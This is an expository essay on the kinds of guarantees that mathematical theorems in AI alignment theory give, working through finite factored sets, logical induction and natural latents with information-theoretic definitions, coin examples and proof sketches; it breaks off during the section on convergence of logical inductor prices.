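# Exact, asymptotic and approximation-robust theorems in AI alignment theory

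## Three kinds of guarantee a theorem can give

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their builders and users intend. Some researchers work on it by proving theorems about an idealised reasoner, or a relation between two reasoners, hoping that the results will apply to real systems that fit the definitions only roughly. How far they apply depends on the kind of guarantee. An exact theorem guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold with no error. An asymptotic theorem describes what holds in the limit of unlimited time or data, but doesn't bound how much is needed to get close to that limit. An approximation-robust theorem bounds the error in its conclusion by a stated function of the errors in its assumptions.

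### Three research programmes

Finite factored sets are a tool for inferring what comes before what from statistics alone. Judea Pearl's standard method starts from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts from a bare set of possible worlds and considers the ways of writing it as a product of independent coordinates, called factors. He proposes using factored sets in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, to define what it means for such an agent to observe a fact. He also proposes using them to compare concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could sort such symbols by colour and number, or into "blue 0 or green 1" and "green 0 or blue 1", and the theory gives a formal sense in which colour and number are more primitive.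 *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory so that one model can include both the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles, and names the interpretation of neural networks as an application of interest. The central theorem is an exact equivalence.

Logical induction deals with uncertainty that no observation can remove. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, which no reasoner with a finite computer can manage. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and revises them daily, so that no efficient bettor with limited losses can win without bound against it. Any process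 with this property is called a logical inductor. Logical inductors matter for alignment mostly because of self-reference. They come to hold accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and to trust their future beliefs over their present ones, without falling into the usual paradoxes. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that these properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". Learning theory, the mathematics of how performance improves with data, addresses a similar question about empirical uncertainty. It usually measures regret, which is how much worse a learner does than the best policy in some comparison class. Some of its results establish only a limit, while others give a rate, which is an explicit bound on the distance from the limit after n steps or samples.

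The third programme concerns translation between minds. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. For example, the unknown bias of a die can explain a run of rolls. Two agents, Alice and Bob, may agree on every prediction and still use quite different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. They give two conditions, both of which may hold only approximately. According to the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, if Bob is a neural network, such a result would let a researcher match something inside the network to something a person recognises in the world. The essay also says the result matters for teaching a system human values, because people care about friends and trees, which are latent variables in human models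 of the world, and a system has to find those concepts before it can pursue what people want.

### Measuring error in bits

The statement "X and Y are independent" is either true or false. To say that it is nearly true, we need a quantity that is zero when the statement holds and small when it almost holds. Information theory provides several such quantities, and the errors in the natural latents theorems are measured in units of information.

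The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, so Wentworth and Lorell can express "Y is approximately a function of X" as H(Y|X) ≤ ε.

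Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Conditional independence is the same idea with a third variable in hand. X and Y are independent given Z when, for someone who already knows Z, Y carries no further information about X; in symbols, P(x,y,z) P(z) = P(x,z) P(y,z) for all values x, y and z. The matching quantity is the conditional mutual information:

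I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z)

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence from P to Q is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is not symmetric. The divergence from a double-headed coin to a fair coin is 1 bit, but the divergence from the fair coin to the double-headed coin is infinite, because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the double-headed coin never does. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence from the true joint distribution of X and Y to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

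For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let S be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The odd sorting of coloured numbers above has the same structure. Each of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy, and any two together have 2 bits, so any two are independent. All three together also have only 2 bits, since any two determine the third. Hence I(X₁;X₂) = 0, while I(X₁;X₂|S) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit, because someone who knows whether the coins match can work out one coin from the other.

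If the second coin instead lands 0 with probability 0.51, the four combinations of X₁ and S, each of which had probability 0.25, have probabilities 0.255, 0.245, 0.245 and 0.255. X₁ and S are no longer independent, and their mutual information is about 0.00029 bits. X₁ and X₂ remain independent, as they would under any biases. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to distinguish independence that comes from the structure of a process from independence that depends on particular probabilities. They mistakenly put the 51% on X₁, which leaves X₁ and S independent as long as X₂ is fair, but their point holds when X₂ is biased instead.

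### The three forms

Write h for the error in a theorem's assumptions and c for the error in its conclusion, both zero or positive. An exact theorem has the form:

if h = 0, then c = 0

An asymptotic theorem concerns a process that runs over time, with an error cₙ on day n:

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that cₙ < ε for all n ≥ N

An approximation-robust theorem has the form:

c ≤ f(h), with f explicit and f(0) = 0

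The coin example gives one theorem of each kind. The exact theorem is that X₁ and S are independent if X₂ is perfectly fair. It does not apply if X₂ lands heads 51% of the time.

For the robust guarantee, suppose that X₂ is 0 with probability ½ + δ. S takes only two values, so H(S) is at most 1 bit. Given X₁, S is either X₂ or its complement, so H(S|X₁) = H(X₂). Therefore I(X₁;S) ≤ 1 − H(X₂). A coin with probability p has entropy of at least 4p(1 − p), so H(X₂) ≥ 1 − 4δ² and the mutual information is at most 4δ². If X₂ is 0 with probability 51%, the bound is 0.0004 bits and the true value is 0.00029 bits.

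To illustrate the asymptotic guarantee, suppose somebody replaces the second coin every day with a fairer one, so that its bias δₙ tends to zero but never reaches it. The mutual information on day n then tends to zero too. The exact theorem never applies, because the coin is never perfectly fair. The robust theorem applies every day, but it gives a number only if we know how large δₙ is. If the bias on day n is at most 1/n, the bound is 4/n², so the mutual information is at most 0.0001 bits from day 200 onwards.

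The condition f(0) = 0 is not enough on its own. The mutual information between two coins never exceeds 1 bit, so any exact theorem about coins would count as robust if f could be 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. A useful f must also approach 0 as h does, and it must be fixed in advance so that the same f works for every distribution the theorem covers.

Database theorists, who face the same problem when real data break a constraint in a few rows, have definitions that meet both requirements. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) informally poses the question of whether a constraint that follows from others still holds approximately when a database satisfies those others only approximately. In *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (2018), an exact implication holds when zero error in the assumptions forces zero error in the conclusion, and a λ-approximate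 implication holds when the conclusion's error is at most λ times the assumptions' total error, with the same λ for every distribution in the class. The simplest example has λ = 1. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C; and for any distribution, I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B). If the assumptions have errors of 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the conclusion's error is at most 0.03 bits. An approximate implication always yields the exact one when the errors are set to zero, as *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023) notes, but the converse does not follow as easily.

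### What a limit leaves open

The N in the asymptotic form may depend on more than ε. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability of each sentence converges to a limit. This convergence is pointwise, meaning that for any sentence and any ε, there is a day after which that sentence's probability stays within ε of its limit. Convergence would be uniform if, for each ε, the same day worked for every sentence.

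The convergence is not uniform for the paper's algorithm. On any day, the algorithm gives non-zero probability to only finitely many sentences. Each theorem's probability tends to 1, but a formal theory has infinitely many theorems, so on every day infinitely many of them still have probability 0.

A guarantee about the limit also doesn't constrain a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day, so Garrabrant and colleagues treat approximate coherence at finite times as a separate requirement. They give the example of a program that outputs a single number on input 7. A reasoner might be certain that the output is 0 and equally certain that it is 1 until it finishes running the program, and then correct itself. Its beliefs would be consistent in the limit despite being contradictory until then.

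Even where an N exists for each case, there may be no way to compute it. Every program that halts does so at some step, but Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for programs in general, whether they will halt. Logical inductors have a similar limitation. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence and each ε, a deadline after which the sentence's probability must exceed 1 − ε if it is a theorem. One could then test any sentence by checking its probability after the deadlines for smaller and smaller ε. An unprovable sentence would eventually fail, because a logical inductor keeps its limiting probability below 1, and a proof search run in parallel would find the theorems. Together the two searches would decide what is provable, which is impossible for any theory strong enough to describe computer programs. So no logical inductor can have such a computable function.

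Limits in statistics are often more useful because they come with error bounds that can be computed. For example, the fraction of heads in n independent flips of a coin is an estimate of the coin's unknown bias. The chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²), so with 2,000 flips it is within 5 percentage points at least 95% of the time. The bound is uniform, meaning it is the same for every bias.

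### Two axes

A finite-time theorem can still need exact assumptions. The coin-flipping bound is finite-time because it gives a number for every n, but it assumes that the flips are exactly independent. Even if every pair of flips has a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate for a fair coin never falls below 5 percentage points, however many flips there are.

The three labels therefore mix two separate properties: whether the assumptions may be slightly false, and whether the conclusion applies at finite times or only in the limit.

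| | Assumptions must hold exactly | Assumptions may be slightly false |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion holds at finite times, or does not involve time | Finite factored sets; the coin-flipping bound | Natural latents |
| Conclusion holds only in the limit | Logical induction | A coin whose bias eventually stays below δ: in the limit, I(X₁;S) is at most 4δ² |

Logical induction belongs in the left column as well as the bottom row. It assumes that no efficient bettor can exploit the probabilities. If one such bettor exploits a process, however slowly, the process fails the condition and the theorems don't apply to it. The left column is a problem for alignment because an agent inside the world has only approximate knowledge of that world. Garrabrant acknowledges this for factored sets, where an agent might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where a coin came up tails, and the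 assumption might be only approximately true.

A theorem can also give different kinds of guarantee for different assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell let their two conditions on latent variables fail by a small amount and track how much this weakens the conclusion. But when they apply the result to two agents, Alice and Bob, they assume that both assign exactly the same probability to every outcome of their shared observations, which will not be true of a person and a neural network.

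## Exact theorems: finite factored sets

The central theorem about finite factored sets is an equivalence between a property of a finite set that one can check by hand and a property shared by every probability distribution of a certain form.

Garrabrant developed the theory for AI alignment rather than statistics. In *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), an introductory talk he gave while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he wants to reduce existential risk by working out how to align advanced AI, and that he approaches this by trying to become less confused about agency and optimization. He described one such confusion to Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An agent predicts the consequences of a move, the prediction influences the move, and the move causes the consequences. If the prediction and the consequences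 count as one variable, the influences form a loop. Pearl's diagrams, which draw causes as arrows between variables, don't allow loops. One could instead treat the prediction as a coarse version of the consequences, and therefore as a function of them, but Pearl's method is much worse at inferring causes when some variables are functions of others. Factored sets handle such variables from the start.

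### Partitions and factorizations

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the whole set. Each partition corresponds to a question about the elements, and each part to one answer. Take the four strings of two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three of this set's 15 partitions will serve as examples throughout:

- X, the first bit, with parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}
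- Y, the second bit, with parts {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- V, whether the bits are equal, with parts {00, 11} and {01, 10}

These have the same structure as the two coins in the previous section, with V recording whether the coins match.

A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, each with more than one part, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. X and Y form a factorization. For example, "first bit 0, second bit 1" picks out only 01. X and V also form a factorization, as do Y and V. With X and V, "first bit 0, bits unequal" picks out only 01. X, Y and V together do not form one, because no string has first bit 0, second bit 0 and unequal bits. The only other factorization of this set has a single factor, the partition into four separate elements.

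The number of elements in a set equals the product of the numbers of parts in its factors, so every factorization of a set with a prime number of elements has a single factor. Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations of a set of 8 elements and 13,638,241 of a set of 12. A factored set is a set together with one of its factorizations. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness from which one builds every other variable.

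### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part an element is in. If the factors are two bits, X and Y, the history of X is {X} and the history of Y is {Y}. If V is the partition by whether the two bits are equal, its history is {X, Y}, because one needs both bits to know which part an element is in.

It isn't obvious that there is always a single smallest set. The proof uses what Garrabrant calls a chimera function. For elements s and t and a set of factors K, let χ_K(s, t) be the element that agrees with s on the factors in K and with t on all the others. With factors X and Y, χ_{X}(00, 11) is 01, which has the first bit of 00 and the second bit of 11. A set K settles a partition exactly when χ_K(s, t) is always in the same part as s. Now suppose that K and L both settle a partition. Then

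χ_{K∩L}(s, t) = χ_K(χ_L(s, t), t)

The element on the right is in the same part as χ_L(s, t) because K determines the partition, and χ_L(s, t) is in the same part as s because L also determines it. So the factors that K and L share are sufficient, and the intersection of all sufficient sets is the smallest sufficient set.

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One partition is before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also has an extra factor. For the two bits, the answers depend on the factorization:

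| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of V | Orthogonal pair | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y | X and Y before V |
| X and V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V | X and V before Y |
| Y and V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V | Y and V before X |
| The four separate elements | the one factor | the one factor | the one factor | none | none |

Time in this sense is an order of dependence. Garrabrant proves that orthogonality alone determines this order, since partition A is before partition B exactly when every partition orthogonal to B is also orthogonal to A. A coarse partition is never later than a finer version of itself, because whatever determines the finer one also determines the coarse one. The theory might therefore resolve the agent's loop by placing the agent's coarse model of the effects before its decision, and the decision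 before the effects in full detail.

### Conditional orthogonality

Conditioning on a subset E of the elements requires a conditional version of history. The history of a partition X given E is the smallest set of factors K such that, for any s and t in E, the element χ_K(s, t) is in the same part of X as s and is also in E. The requirement that χ_K(s, t) be in E is absent from the unconditional definition, and it can add factors to the history.

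Let the factors be X and Y, and suppose we learn that the bits are equal, so that E is {00, 11}. The history of X within E is {X, Y}, not just {X}, because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. Y has the same history within E, for the same reason. Two partitions A and B are orthogonal given a third, C, if their histories within each part of C share no factor. So X and Y are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given V, which matches the behaviour of the two coins.

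Conditioning can also create orthogonality. Take strings of three bits, with the bits as factors, and compare the pair (first bit, third bit) with the pair (second bit, third bit). Their histories share the third bit, so they are not orthogonal. Conditioning on the third bit reduces the histories to the first bit and the second bit respectively, so the pairs become orthogonal.

### The fundamental theorem

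A probability distribution respects a factorization if the factors are independent under it. The probability of each element is then the product of the probabilities of the parts it belongs to. If the factors are X and Y, for example, the probability of 01 is the probability that the first bit is 0 times the probability that the second is 1.

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that, for any partitions A, B and C of a finite factored set, A and B are orthogonal given C if and only if

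P(a, c) P(b, c) = P(a, b, c) P(c)

for all parts a, b and c, and for every distribution P that respects the factorization. The equation is the definition of conditional independence from the previous section.

The word "every" is essential. If the factors are X and Y, then X and V are not orthogonal, because both histories contain X, but they are still independent when Y is fair, as with the coins. The theorem guarantees only that they are dependent for some choice of biases.

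### The proof

The proof turns events into polynomials. Give every part of every factor its own algebraic variable, so that the factors X and Y yield x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁. The characteristic polynomial Q of an event has one term for each element of the event, and that term is the product of the variables for the element's parts:

- Q(first bit is 0) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁)
- Q(bits are equal) = x₀y₀ + x₁y₁
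- Q(whole set) = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁)

If we substitute the probabilities of the parts for the variables, Q(E) becomes the probability of E. Garrabrant uses these polynomials as a bridge. He shows that orthogonality and independence are each equivalent to the identity

Q(a∩c) Q(b∩c) = Q(a∩b∩c) Q(c)

for all parts a, b and c.

Suppose first that A and B are orthogonal given C, and let K be the history of A within c. By the definition of history, we can swap the factors in K between elements of c without leaving c. Q(c) is therefore the product of a polynomial p in the variables of K and a polynomial q in the remaining variables. Restricting to a changes only p, to p′, and restricting to b changes only q, to q′. Both sides of the identity then equal pp′qq′. Substituting probabilities into the identity gives conditional independence in every distribution that respects the factorization.

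For the converse, suppose that independence holds in every such distribution. Assign any positive numbers to the variables, and divide the numbers for each factor by their sum. The results define a probability distribution that respects the factorization, so the identity holds for them. It also holds for the original numbers, because the division rescales both sides equally. The difference between the two sides is therefore a polynomial that equals zero at every positive input, so it must be the zero polynomial.

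We still have to show that the identity implies orthogonality. Suppose the identity holds and some factor f is in the histories of both A and B within c. The factors fall into blocks, which are the smallest groups that we can swap without leaving c, and Q(c) is a product of irreducible polynomials, one for each block. Let r be the polynomial for the block that contains f. By the identity, r divides Q(a∩c) Q(b∩c) for every a and b. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of the two terms, so r divides Q(a∩c) for every a or Q(b∩c) for every b. If r divides Q(a∩c) for every a, then the factors outside the block determine A within c, so f is not in A's history, which contradicts our assumption. If r divides Q(b∩c) for every b, the same argument shows that f is not in B's history.

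The two bits illustrate both outcomes. Given that the bits are equal, Q(c) is x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, which is irreducible and does not divide x₀y₀ times x₀y₀. So X and Y are not orthogonal given V, as we found by swapping. For X and V without conditioning, the difference between the two sides is

Q(whole set) Q(00) − Q(first bit is 0) Q(bits are equal) = x₀x₁(y₀ + y₁)(y₀ − y₁)

This is not the zero polynomial. But it is zero when y₀ = y₁, which is the fair second coin.

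### Inferring time from two bits

Suppose we observe two bits with the following probabilities:

| Outcome | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The first bit is 0 with probability 0.6, and the bits are equal with probability 0.8. The product, 0.48, is the probability of 00, and the other outcomes also match, so X and V are exactly independent. X and Y are far from independent, because the second bit is 0 with probability 0.56, and independence would give 00 a probability of only 0.336.

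A noisy channel would produce these numbers if it took the first bit as input, flipped it 20% of the time whatever its value, and output the result as the second bit. Pearl's method cannot find the direction from X and Y alone, because an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X fit every joint distribution of the two equally well. Garrabrant finds the direction by also using V.

His argument allows for factors that are not among the partitions we can see. A model of the data is any finite factored set together with a function from its elements to the four outcomes, so many hidden states can give the same outcome. Take any model in which X and V are orthogonal and V is not constant, and write h for the history of a partition in that model.

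1. The second bit and the answer to "are they equal?" settle the first bit, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
3. The two bits settle V, so every factor in h(V) is in h(X) or h(Y). Again none is in h(X), so all of h(V) is in h(Y).
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

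So X is strictly before Y in every such model, however many hidden factors it has. If the second bit were the original, the channel would have to be a peculiar one that flips 0 about 14% of the time and 1 about 27% of the time.

The argument extends to longer chains. Garrabrant adds a third bit that Y doesn't determine. This bit depends on X and on V, but is orthogonal to each of them given Y. It follows that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before the third bit. To show that these assumptions are consistent, he gives a model with 12 hidden states that map to the 8 visible strings. The model's third factor has three values, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or make it copy the second bit.

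We inferred orthogonality from independence in a single distribution, which goes beyond the fundamental theorem because orthogonality requires independence in every distribution that respects the factorization. This step is reasonable because, if two partitions are not orthogonal, the difference in the proof is a non-zero polynomial, and the zeros of such a polynomial have zero volume. Biases drawn at random from a continuous range would therefore produce an accidental independence with probability zero.

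But people design coins to be fair, and many processes are symmetric. If the sender in the example chooses 0 and 1 equally often, the four probabilities become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and V is independent of Y as well as of X. The argument would then put X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, so no factored set can reproduce both independences. Also, a finite sample never shows that an independence is exact, and a later section covers what one can still conclude when it holds only approximately.

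### What exactness buys

Because orthogonality and independence are equivalent, the definition of orthogonality misses no independences. A proof only that orthogonality implies independence would still be useful, but it would leave this open. The equivalence also reduces a question about infinitely many distributions to checking a finite number of swaps.

Pearl's d-separation criterion already gives an exact equivalence of this kind, identifying every conditional independence that a causal diagram implies among its variables. The fundamental theorem covers every partition of the set, including those, like V, that no one listed as variables.

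The equivalence also justifies requiring that a swap stay inside E, which might otherwise look arbitrary. Without this requirement, the history of X given that the bits are equal would be {X} and the history of Y would be {Y}, so the two fair coins would count as orthogonal given V even though one then completely determines the other. An exact result can also show that no other definition works, whereas an approximate one could show that a definition is close to what we want. In *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), Matthias Mayer lists six requirements for a notion of history, one of which is that disjoint histories coincide with independence in every allowed distribution. He proves that the six requirements determine history uniquely, apart from events of probability zero.

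Orthogonality also satisfies a rule that independence doesn't. If A is orthogonal to B and to C, it is orthogonal to the pair (B, C). For independence, the rule fails when V is whether two fair coins match, because V is independent of each coin but the two together determine it.

The proofs are almost entirely finite algebra. A finite check can also determine whether one partition is before another in a given factored set, but determining whether it must be before the other in every model of some data involves models of unlimited size. Garrabrant does not know whether any algorithm can always answer that second question. An upper bound on the size of the models one needs to examine would be enough to provide such an algorithm.

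### Infinite spaces

Garrabrant writes that he assumed finiteness "fairly gratuitously" and that many of the results probably extend to the infinite case. Allowing infinitely many factors might make it possible to treat continuous time, and perhaps physics. But two of his examples, which both use an infinite sequence of coin flips with each flip as a factor, show that the extension can't be automatic.

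The first concerns whether the sequence has finitely many heads. Changing finitely many flips doesn't affect the answer, so any set of flips that determines it still does after one flip is removed. There is therefore no smallest such set, and hence no history. The second involves the events "every flip is tails" and "every flip is heads". Each depends on every flip, so they should not be orthogonal. But if the flips are independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, and an event of probability zero is independent of every other event. The two are therefore independent in every distribution that respects the factorization, which contradicts the fundamental theorem. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds when there are finitely many factors, even if those factors have infinitely many parts.

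Mayer proves a version for any number of factors of any size, after three changes to the set-up.

He fixes a reference distribution under which the factors are independent, and considers only distributions that keep them independent and give probability zero to the same events as the reference. This resolves both of Garrabrant's examples. Under any reference distribution, at least one of "all tails" and "all heads" has probability zero, so its history is empty. "Finitely many heads" has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, so its history is also empty.

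The history of A given C becomes a set of factors that varies with the value of C. In the finite theory, we can condition on each value of C separately. If C is continuous, each of its values may have probability zero, so Mayer has to choose the sets for all values at once. This choice is unique only up to events of probability zero.

The last change replaces the rule that a swap must stay inside the event. Mayer instead requires the factors in the history to be independent of all the other factors given C. He proves that if this holds under the reference distribution, it holds under all the others.

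He needs the change because the swap rule fails even with two factors. He constructs a variable C such that, over a region of the space, learning its value leaves exactly four possible points, which form a two-by-two rectangle. We can therefore swap either factor freely, and on a finite set this would make the factors independent given C. But under the uniform distribution the four points are not equally likely, because his construction shrinks areas around one of them. With one choice of parameters, three points have weight 1 and the fourth has weight 15/16. Each factor takes its more likely value with probability 32/63. Both do so together with probability 16/63, or about 0.254, but independence would require about 0.258. Garrabrant's definition, carried over unchanged, would count the factors as orthogonal given C, so his conjecture can't hold in that literal form if conditional independence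 has its usual meaning for continuous variables.

With these changes, the theorem has the same form as before. A and B are independent given C in every allowed distribution if and only if their histories given C share no factor, except on an event of probability zero.

The harder half of the proof starts from a neat observation about mixtures. Suppose that A and B are independent in every allowed distribution, and let P and P′ be two allowed distributions that differ only in the probabilities of one factor. An equal mixture of P and P′ is also allowed, so A and B are independent under all three. Some algebra then gives, for any events a about A and b about B,

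(P(a) − P′(a)) (P(b) − P′(b)) = 0

Changing one factor can therefore affect the probabilities of A or of B, but not both. Mayer proves the same result conditional on C, then shows that the factors that don't affect A are exactly those outside A's history.

This theorem is as exact as the finite one. It ignores events of probability zero, but this introduces no tolerance, since an event with a probability of one in a billion still counts in full. The theorem doesn't cover every infinite process. Mayer thinks it very likely that the theory extends to processes that move in discrete steps, where each step depends on earlier ones. He considers it unclear whether it extends to processes in continuous time, because one can't change the probabilities between two moments independently of the rest.

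### Exact structure in an inexact world

Garrabrant's proposed definition of observation shows how strict an exact condition can be. It uses one partition to represent an agent's options and another to represent everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, given that the event doesn't happen, orthogonal to everything it cares about. The agent can then safely act as though the event has happened.

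For example, suppose there are four worlds, whose factors are whether it rains and whether the agent takes an umbrella, and the agent cares only about whether it gets wet. The agent observes the rain, because its choice doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference to its wetness on dry days. If it also slightly dislikes carrying an umbrella in the sun, its choice matters on dry days, so by the definition it no longer observes the rain. This is true however small the dislike is, because the definition doesn't cover approximate observation.

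Predictions raise the same problem. A coarse version of the outcome is never later than the outcome, and this removes the loop. But a forecast that is right 99% of the time is not a coarse version of the outcome. Its errors come from a separate source, so its history contains a factor that the outcome's history lacks, and the definition of time no longer puts the forecast before the outcome. Garrabrant conceded this to Filan, saying that a noisy approximation would not get the arrow that a true coarsening gets.

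He defends exactness as a property of the model. The outputs of two calculators working on the same sum are not strictly functions of each other, since either calculator could malfunction, but they are in a high-level description, and nobody analyses a system in full detail. This is a reasonable account of how people use models, but it doesn't bound how wrong a conclusion can be when the high-level model leaves out a one-in-a-thousand malfunction. Neither the fundamental theorem nor Mayer's extension contains such a bound.

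Garrabrant describes another obstacle. He hopes to use factored sets, with probabilities from a logical inductor, to work out which mathematical facts depend on which others. If the four outcomes of two bits are equally likely, X, Y and V are pairwise independent, like the fair coins. As with the symmetric channel, no factored set reproduces all of these independences. He expects this distribution to appear many times, at least approximately, in a logical inductor's probabilities, and he doesn't know how to infer an order from it.

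## Limit theorems: logical induction

Unlike the theorems about finite factored sets, which involve no passage of time, almost all theorems about logical inductors concern what eventually happens to their probabilities. The definition of a logical inductor also concerns eventual behavior.

### Prices and traders

A logical inductor's daily probabilities must be computable, and they act as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The market must buy and sell shares at these prices.

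A slow proof search, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process, runs alongside the market. Their standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. By day n, the search has found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems found so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. New theorems rule out some of these worlds, but those that remain may contain contradictions that the search hasn't exposed yet.

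A trader is a program that issues an order each day to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. The order is a function of the prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" and, if φ is 3 cents cheaper, buy 0.03 shares of φ and sell 0.03 shares of "not not φ". A trader is efficient if it computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

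Orders must also vary continuously with prices, because sentences can refer to their own prices. If the language can describe the market, it contains a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and buyers win, while at 60 cents it is false and sellers win. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore win at every price. If its order must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it doesn't trade, and the market can be set to that price.

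### What counts as exploiting the market

A trader's net worth is its cash balance plus the value of its shares, which depends on the world. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the search proves the sentence on day 100, the trader's worst position is on day 99, when it has spent $49.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 100 it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

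The floor excludes traders that are only lucky in some worlds. A trader that buys a share every day in a sentence the axioms never settle gains without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true, but loses without limit in the worlds where it is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible, so this trader violates the floor.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, neither of two sentences can be proved, but "one or the other is true" can be. A trader buys 10 shares of one at 20 cents and 10 of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the search proves that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

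Exploitation requires unlimited winnings, so a market can lose a trillion dollars to a trader and still be a logical inductor, as long as the losses stop. Replacing a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any finite tables of numbers, however absurd, also leaves it a logical inductor. If a trader exploited the altered market, a copy of that trader could exploit the original by making no trades for the first million days and using a stored record of the altered prices in its later calculations. The copy would succeed because skipping those days changes its net worth by only a limited amount. The criterion therefore does not constrain prices over any finite period.

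### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm, slightly simplified here, starts from a numbered list of all efficient traders. Trader k joins on day k with 2⁻ᵏ dollars, so the traders' starting wealth totals at most $1. The algorithm scales down any order that could lose a trader more than it has in some plausible world. Without this cap, one trader's losses could offset another's winnings when the algorithm adds their orders together. The cap doesn't hamper traders that could exploit the market, because their losses have a fixed limit. For each of them, the list also includes a copy that places the same bets, scaled down so that it can only lose less than its own starting wealth, and the cap never affects that copy.

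Each day the algorithm adds up the capped orders and looks for prices at which the combined order can't make money. Suppose there is one sentence and two traders. At price p, the first orders 10 × (0.7 − p) shares and the second orders 20 × (0.4 − p). The orders sum to 15 − 30p, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys two shares and the second sells two, so the market neither gains nor loses money, whether or not the sentence is true.

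With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm can't solve for each price separately. The proof uses a rule that adds each sentence's net order, in shares, to its price and keeps the result between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, either the net order is zero, the price is $1 and the traders still want to buy, or the price is $0 and they still want to sell. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the combined order makes no money in any world.

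The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for nearby fractions at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Such fractions exist by continuity. The market therefore loses at most $1 in total to the combined traders. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its scaled-down copy would win without limit while the other traders together lost at most their $1 of starting wealth, so the combined winnings would exceed the $1 bound.

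### Convergence

A trading argument shows why the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could exploit the market by buying a share on each fall and selling it on each rise, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never risking more than 40. The same argument applies to any pair of prices, so swings of any given size must eventually stop. The full proof smooths the buying and selling thresholds to keep the orders continuous.

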